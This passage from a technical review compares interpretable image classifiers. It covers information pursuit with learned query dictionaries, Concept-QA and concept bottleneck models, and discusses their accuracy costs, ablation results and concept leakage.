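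Taken literally, several of these steps don't support the conclusion. A yes to "anemone" should point to the sea anemone, which is one of the classes, and away from the jellyfish. A nautilus is neither an insect nor a slug, so a correct no to the last query could not rule it out. The inference works only if CLIP tends to answer yes for nautilus photographs. A reader assumes each phrase has its ordinary meaning, but the classifier learned from CLIP's answers, including the wrong ones. An error that recurs for a class is as useful for prediction as a correct answer.

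The explanation of "UFO" is similar. The bell of a jellyfish plausibly looks like a flying saucer, but the researchers supplied that interpretation after seeing the answer. This resembles the naming by hand that the 2025 method was supposed to make unnecessary, although the phrase now limits the possible interpretations.

Kolek and colleagues point out the anemone error themselves and say the method's main limitation is CLIP's noisy answers, which limit both accuracy and the quality of explanations. The amount of noise depends on the phrases and the CLIP model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had tested the same rule and one other, and found that they matched their hand labels only about half to two-thirds of the time. Their CLIP model was smaller than the one Kolek and colleagues used, so the 2025 answers may be better.

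### Better answers than CLIP's

*Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) distinguishes the true answer to a query, such as whether a skin lesion is elevated, from a model's estimate of that answer. The usual assumption that a dictionary is sufficient concerns the true answers, but at test time the classifier has only the estimates. In the 2025 method for learning dictionaries, the choice of phrases also depends on the estimates. A dictionary that suits CLIP's errors may not be the best for a more accurate model, so replacing CLIP would probably mean learning the phrases again.

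In their 2024 paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small network, Concept-QA, to give yes/no answers in place of the soft CLIP scores that Chan and colleagues had used. They had no human labels to train it on, so they made approximate ones. For each class and phrase, they asked GPT whether the phrase was important for recognizing the class. If GPT's answer was no, they labeled every training image of that class "no" for the phrase. Otherwise, they used CLIP's rescaled score as the probability of a yes. A tiger photograph would get a no for "a garment" whatever its CLIP score, but its label for "white" would depend on that score, since some tigers are white.

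On the hand-labelled sample, Concept-QA was right 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the dataset. Accuracy can be misleading here because most phrases do not apply to most images. On CIFAR-100, another model hardly ever gave a correct yes but still scored 86%, more than Concept-QA's 80%. The F1 score is more informative because it is high only if a model finds most of the concepts that are present and rarely reports absent ones. Concept-QA had a higher F1 score than the rescaled CLIP answers on all five datasets, with 0.56 against 0.27 on ImageNet and 0.38 against 0.24 on CIFAR-100. It still makes mistakes, which can misdirect later questions. In one example, a wrong no to whether a shark lives near water led to a series of questions about snakes before a query about marine animals corrected the search.

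V-IP with Concept-QA used GPT's phrases without dictionary learning and reached 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an average of 5.5 queries, and 77.3% on CIFAR-100 after an average of 21.3. Kolek and colleagues' learned phrases, with answers from a larger CLIP model, reached 95.12% after 10 queries and 75.20% after 50. The comparison is rough because the stopping rules differ, but on these two datasets better answers seem to have helped at least as much as better questions. On birds, the learned dictionary did better, reaching 74.52% after 100 queries, against 70.8% for Concept-QA with all 208 answers.

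Part of Concept-QA's advantage may come from recognizing the class rather than from detecting concepts more accurately. Its training labels depend on the class, so the network could learn to recognize a tiger and give the answers typical of tigers without checking the image for each concept. Those answers would still carry information about the class.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested BLIP-2, a large vision-language model that can answer questions about images, as an alternative to Concept-QA. It was about as accurate on most datasets but took 1.52 seconds per image and query, compared with 0.04 seconds for Concept-QA. They estimated that one pass of V-IP training on ImageNet would take 4,128 GPU hours with BLIP-2 and half an hour with Concept-QA.

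The group has since used a language model to answer queries about text. In *IP-CRR*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025) classified chest radiology reports using 520 short medical facts as queries. They extracted about 590,000 facts from more than 220,000 reports, grouped them into clusters and kept the fact nearest each cluster's centre, removing near-duplicates. They then used Flan-T5-large, a general-purpose language model, to determine whether a report supported each fact, contradicted it or left it open ("unknown"). The "unknown" answer is useful when a report lacks the relevant information, such as whether the heart is enlarged. CLIP's rule for images allows only a yes or no for each phrase.

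For lung opacity, Ge and colleagues reached an average precision of 0.95 with 30 queries and 0.972 with all of them. Average precision is 1 when a model ranks every report with the disease above every report without it. A medical language model fine-tuned on the task scored 0.984. The gap was much wider for calcification of the aorta, where Ge and colleagues scored 0.578 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.992. The experiments measured the accuracy of the diagnoses but not of Flan-T5's answers, so they do not show how much of the gap came from wrong answers and how much from missing questions. Ge and colleagues list their reliance on a general-purpose model as a limitation.

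Kolek and colleagues leave combining learned phrases with a better answering model to future work. Concept-QA looks like a natural candidate, since it takes a phrase's CLIP vector as input and gradients could pass through it to the dictionary. The obstacle is the time needed to produce its training labels. GPT took one to two minutes to judge 200 phrases for one class, so judging all 300,000 phrases for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would take 250 to 500 hours at that speed. Fewer labels would be needed if the network could learn from a small part of the universe and generalize to the rest.

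## What interpretability costs, and how the method compares with concept bottleneck models

In the 2025 tests, the learned dictionaries were more accurate than GPT's lists on all six datasets, which narrowed the gap to the black-box baseline but did not close it. A linear classifier trained directly on the image vectors of a smaller CLIP model gives a rough idea of the remaining gap. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it reached 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 83.1% on CIFAR-100 and 80.0% on birds. The learned dictionaries fell about 1, 8 and 5 points short, despite using a larger CLIP model.

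When Concept-QA answered the queries on ImageNet, V-IP reached 68.2% accuracy after an average of 49.6 queries and 73.8% with all 4,523 answers, while the linear classifier reached 80.2%. Stopping early therefore accounts for 5.6 points of the 12-point shortfall, and the questions and their answers account for the other 6.4.

### The price of yes/no answers and written phrases

Kolek and colleagues measured the downside of two design choices by removing one at a time. One variant kept the phrases but gave the networks soft answers. The other kept yes/no answers but used each learned vector directly as the query, as in the 2023 method.

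| Dataset | Queries allowed | Full method | Soft answers | Free vectors | Cost of yes/no answers (points) | Cost of phrases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 98.73% | 99.49% | 99.62% | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.12% | 96.92% | 97.42% | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.20% | 82.45% | 79.93% | 7.25 | 4.73 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 83.99% | 87.73% | 84.92% | 3.74 | 0.93 |
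| CUB-200 (birds) | 100 | 74.52% | 81.65% | 77.54% | 7.13 | 3.02 |
| Stanford Cars | 100 | 82.39% | 87.20% | 82.06% | 4.81 | −0.33 |

Restricting answers to yes or no lowers accuracy more than restricting queries to phrases on the four datasets with a hundred or more classes. Both losses are small on RIVAL-10, though yes/no answers still multiply the error rate there by 2.5, from 0.51% to 1.27% of images. On Stanford Cars, phrases do slightly better than free vectors, but the difference may be chance. The experiment has no run with both restrictions removed, so adding the two losses would not give the total accuracy lost to interpretability.

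Kolek and colleagues state that their accuracy gains don't reduce interpretability. They also write that the two constraints improve interpretability while "widening the gap to black-box methods". These statements are consistent because they use different baselines. A learned dictionary is more accurate than GPT's list and still consists of written phrases with yes/no answers, but it is as much as seven points less accurate than a model without those constraints. The first claim therefore applies only to the form of the queries, not to the loss of clarity when learning replaces "wide mouth" with "freight maul".

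On CIFAR-10, four unnamed queries reached about 95% in the 2023 version of the paper, and ten named ones reached 95.12% in the 2025 version. These results are not directly comparable, because the training procedure and the rule for turning scores into answers both changed, and the free vectors of 2025 reached 97.42% after ten answers, above even the 2023 black-box baseline. The difference of six queries therefore doesn't measure the effect of naming them. The ablation is better evidence because it changes one thing at a time.

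All these figures measure the loss in accuracy. Kolek and colleagues report no test with human readers, so nobody has measured the gain in interpretability. One could run the interpretability test of Chattopadhyay and colleagues with real people by asking them to answer a model's queries for new images and checking whether they agree with the model.

### An ordered series or a set of weights

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) pay a similar price for a different kind of explanation. With the usual linear layer, a CBM gives each class *c* the score

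$$b_c+\sum_{j} w_{cj}\,s_j(x)$$

where *sⱼ*(*x*) is the image's score for concept *j* and *w*<sub>cj</sub> is the weight of that concept for the class. The explanation lists the products *w*<sub>cj</sub>*sⱼ*(*x*), usually starting with the largest. Every concept with a nonzero weight contributes at once, and its weight is the same whatever the other concepts' scores are.

IP's explanation is a sequence of queries, and each answer affects which query comes next. In the 2023 version, the first two queries are the same for a deer and a dog from CIFAR-10. The first separates vehicles from animals, which leaves six classes with roughly equal probability. The second picks out cats, dogs and frogs. For the deer, the answer is no, which leaves bird, deer and horse, so the next query is about hoofed animals and the last is about horses. The answer is yes for the dog, so the queries after that differ.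 A reader can see the probabilities change after every answer.

A CBM's list can run to hundreds of terms, so papers usually show only the top few. To test how much this leaves out, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, took CBMs trained on the bird photographs, kept only the five largest weights for each class and counted how many predictions changed. For label-free CBM and LaBo, two models that get their concepts from a language model, 49% and 81% of predictions changed. For their own model, trained to use about five concepts per class, only 0.12% changed.

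An IP series has no such hidden remainder, since the classifier receives only the answers in the history. V-IP's classifier is a two-layer neural network, though, so a reader can see that an answer raised the probability of "deer" but cannot calculate the increase from a published weight. The increase also depends on the earlier answers. A linear CBM makes that calculation simple, which helps when correcting a mistake. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, corrected some wrong bird predictions by changing a single concept score. In IP, correcting an early answer can change all the later questions.

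### Two earlier ways to fill gaps in a concept set

CBMs depend on their concept lists as much as IP does. Researchers had also learned concepts from data before Kolek and colleagues did. The methods differ mainly in when they must convert a learned vector into a phrase.

Yan and colleagues left that step until after training. They learned *K* vectors in CLIP space together with a linear classifier, using the loss

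$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{(e_j-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(e_j-\mu)}$$

The first term is the classification error. The second is the Mahalanobis distance of each vector *eⱼ* from the CLIP vectors of GPT-3's phrases, which have mean μ and covariance matrix *S*. This term discourages the learned vectors from moving far from the phrases' vectors. After training, the algorithm replaces each learned vector with the nearest unused phrase and trains a new linear classifier on the phrases' scores.

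The method found compact lists of phrases. With 32 phrases for 200 bird species, accuracy was 60.27%, compared with 40.58% for 32 phrases drawn at random from the same pool and 32.76% for 32 chosen by clustering. Without the distance term, accuracy with 32 phrases was 55.88%, but the term made no improvement with 8 or 16. The method's weakness is that the classification loss doesn't take the phrases into account, so a vector may be excellent for telling species apart while its nearest phrase is mediocre.

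*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents Res-CBM, a method that adds a few free vectors to an ordinary list of concepts. Each training step first updates the classifier that uses the named concepts, then freezes it and trains the free vectors to correct the remaining errors, so that they capture what the list lacks. Res-CBM converts these vectors into named concepts one at a time.

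To name the missing concepts, Res-CBM replaces its free vectors one at a time, settling on a concept for each before moving to the next, until none are left. Each new vector has to help classification and stay close to entries in a candidate list of nouns and adjectives. The penalty for distance from the list is one minus the vector's average similarity to the closest few candidates. One run added "nectar", which helped to separate honeybees from dragonflies. The researchers attribute this to honeybees often gathering nectar from flowers, which means the concept may detect the flower rather than anything about the insect.

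The added concepts raised average accuracy from 58.12% to 70.09% across the bird photographs and five groups of images from a dataset with labelled attributes. Accuracy on birds rose least, from 59.87% to 62.43%, and remained below the 65.13% of a CBM trained on human labels. Shang and colleagues name the candidate list for such fine-grained datasets as a limitation. The query universe of Kolek and colleagues probably shares this limitation, but their method's loss always depends on real phrases, so it avoids the mismatch in Yan and colleagues' approach.

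### A comparison that uses the whole dictionary

Kolek and colleagues compared their learned dictionaries with four CBMs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using RN50, a weaker CLIP model. Their method outperformed Res-CBM on both datasets. The table also includes two other results from Shang and colleagues using RN50, one for label-free CBM and one for a linear classifier on the image vectors, which has no interpretability constraint.

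| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Concepts or queries | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Concepts or queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dictionary, soft answers | 88.55% | 128 | 68.02% | 823 |
| Res-CBM | 88.03% | 247 | 67.91% | 387 |
| Label-free CBM | 86.77% | 143 | 67.45% | 892 |
| Linear classifier on image vectors | 88.58% | none | 69.95% | none |

The learned dictionary is only slightly more accurate than Res-CBM. Each test set has 10,000 images, so its 0.11-point lead on CIFAR-100 amounts to 11 images, which is well within chance. Its 0.52-point lead on CIFAR-10 amounts to 52 images, which is harder to dismiss, but the comparison still relies on one accuracy figure for each method. The dictionary needed about half as many concepts as Res-CBM on CIFAR-10 and more than twice as many on CIFAR-100.

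The query budgets matter more than the leads. Kolek and colleagues matched their dictionary sizes to those in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' 2024 paper, which were 128 for CIFAR-10 and 824 for CIFAR-100. A budget of 128 therefore covers the whole CIFAR-10 dictionary, and a budget of 823 covers all of the CIFAR-100 dictionary or all but one query. Once every query has been used, the order in which the querier selected them doesn't affect the result. The classifier then receives all the concept scores, which makes it a CBM with a small neural network in place of the linear layer.

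The comparison also uses soft answers, which the researchers had rejected as uninterpretable in 2023. Using them is fairer to the CBMs, which also use soft scores. The comparison shows that the learned phrases are at least as useful to a classifier as the concepts in earlier CBMs. But it doesn't evaluate short explanations or yes/no answers, which are the reasons to use IP.

### Why random words can classify birds

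High accuracy with many soft scores is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with random strings of one to five English words. A linear classifier on the CLIP scores was as accurate with 512 random strings as with 512 real attributes. Accuracy barely fell with 256 strings but dropped sharply with 64.

This happens because a classifier that can weight the scores freely can recover the original image vector and use it, even when the concepts are meaningless. Suppose an image vector had only two components, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and two meaningless concepts gave the scores *s*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *s*₂ = *z*₁ − 2*z*₂. Then *z*₁ = (2*s*₁ + *s*₂)/3 and *z*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/3.

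Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. They considered *k* concept vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution, image vectors with *d* components and any linear classifier with weights *w*. The best linear classifier on the *k* random scores reproduces the original classifier's output with an expected squared error of at most

$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 & \text{if } k<d\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d\end{cases}$$

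where λ<sub>max</sub> is the variance of the image vectors in the direction where they vary most. As soon as there are as many random concepts as components, nothing is lost. Shang and colleagues had made the same point about invertibility and recommended using fewer than *d* concepts.

RN50's image vectors have 1,024 components, so neither 128 nor 823 concepts is enough for exact recovery. With 823 random concepts, the bound falls to about 20% of its starting value, and with 128 it falls only to 87.5%. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain the accuracy of the learned dictionaries, whose phrases are not random. A linear classifier for ten classes uses only ten weight vectors, and training can select 128 phrases whose scores together reproduce those ten well. The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with this, since the learned dictionary classifies three fewer images correctly than the linear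 classifier. Phrases whose meanings had little to do with the classes could give the same accuracy.

The argument is much weaker for a short series of yes/no answers. A yes/no answer discards the exact score, so the classifier can't solve for the image vector as in the two-component example. Enough random yes/no answers would still reveal the vector's approximate direction, but ten reveal very little. Random concepts also do badly when a model can use only a few of them. When Srivastava and colleagues limited each class to an average of five nonzero weights, random scores reached 29.52% on CIFAR-100, against 65.73% for their own model. The argument still calls for some caution with birds and cars, where the 2025 method may use 100 questions.

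### Leakage with better concept labels

Random words are the extreme case of leakage, since all the class information in their scores is unrelated to what the words mean. Yes/no answers limit leakage but cannot prevent it, because errors that recur for a class still help identify that class.

One proposed remedy is getting better labels from newer models. Srivastava and colleagues labeled training images with Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a written description. They kept only concepts the model could locate in at least one image, which excluded concepts such as "loud music". Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested this approach and several others on datasets with human or built-in concept labels.

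They found that a model could predict classes well even when it identified concepts poorly. One task was to say whether a synthetic picture contained a red pill-shaped object. Label-free CBM scored 0.96 for its class predictions, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on the true concept labels. For concept accuracy, where 1 is again perfect, it scored only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the other model.

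To measure leakage, the researchers ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They trained one classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the model's predictions for the same concepts, then repeated this with more and more concepts. If the predictions identify the class better than the true labels do, they must contain information about the class that the true labels lack. The leakage score is 0 when this never happens and at most 1.

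On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes, the model with Grounding DINO labels had a leakage score of 0.92, compared with 0.42 for LaBo and 0.41 for a CBM trained on human labels. Human labels therefore don't prevent leakage, and a method designed to control it can have more. On birds, the same three models scored 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10, respectively. These scores are probably low partly because the labels were set by majority vote within each species, which makes the true labels so informative that predictions can add little.

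Debole and colleagues conclude that leakage remains an open problem even when the concept list is sufficient for the task. They used the same list for every model, so their results concern the answers rather than the choice of questions. Running their test on a learned query dictionary would require true answers for every phrase in it, including unclear ones such as "freight maul", for which someone would first have to define what counts as a yes.
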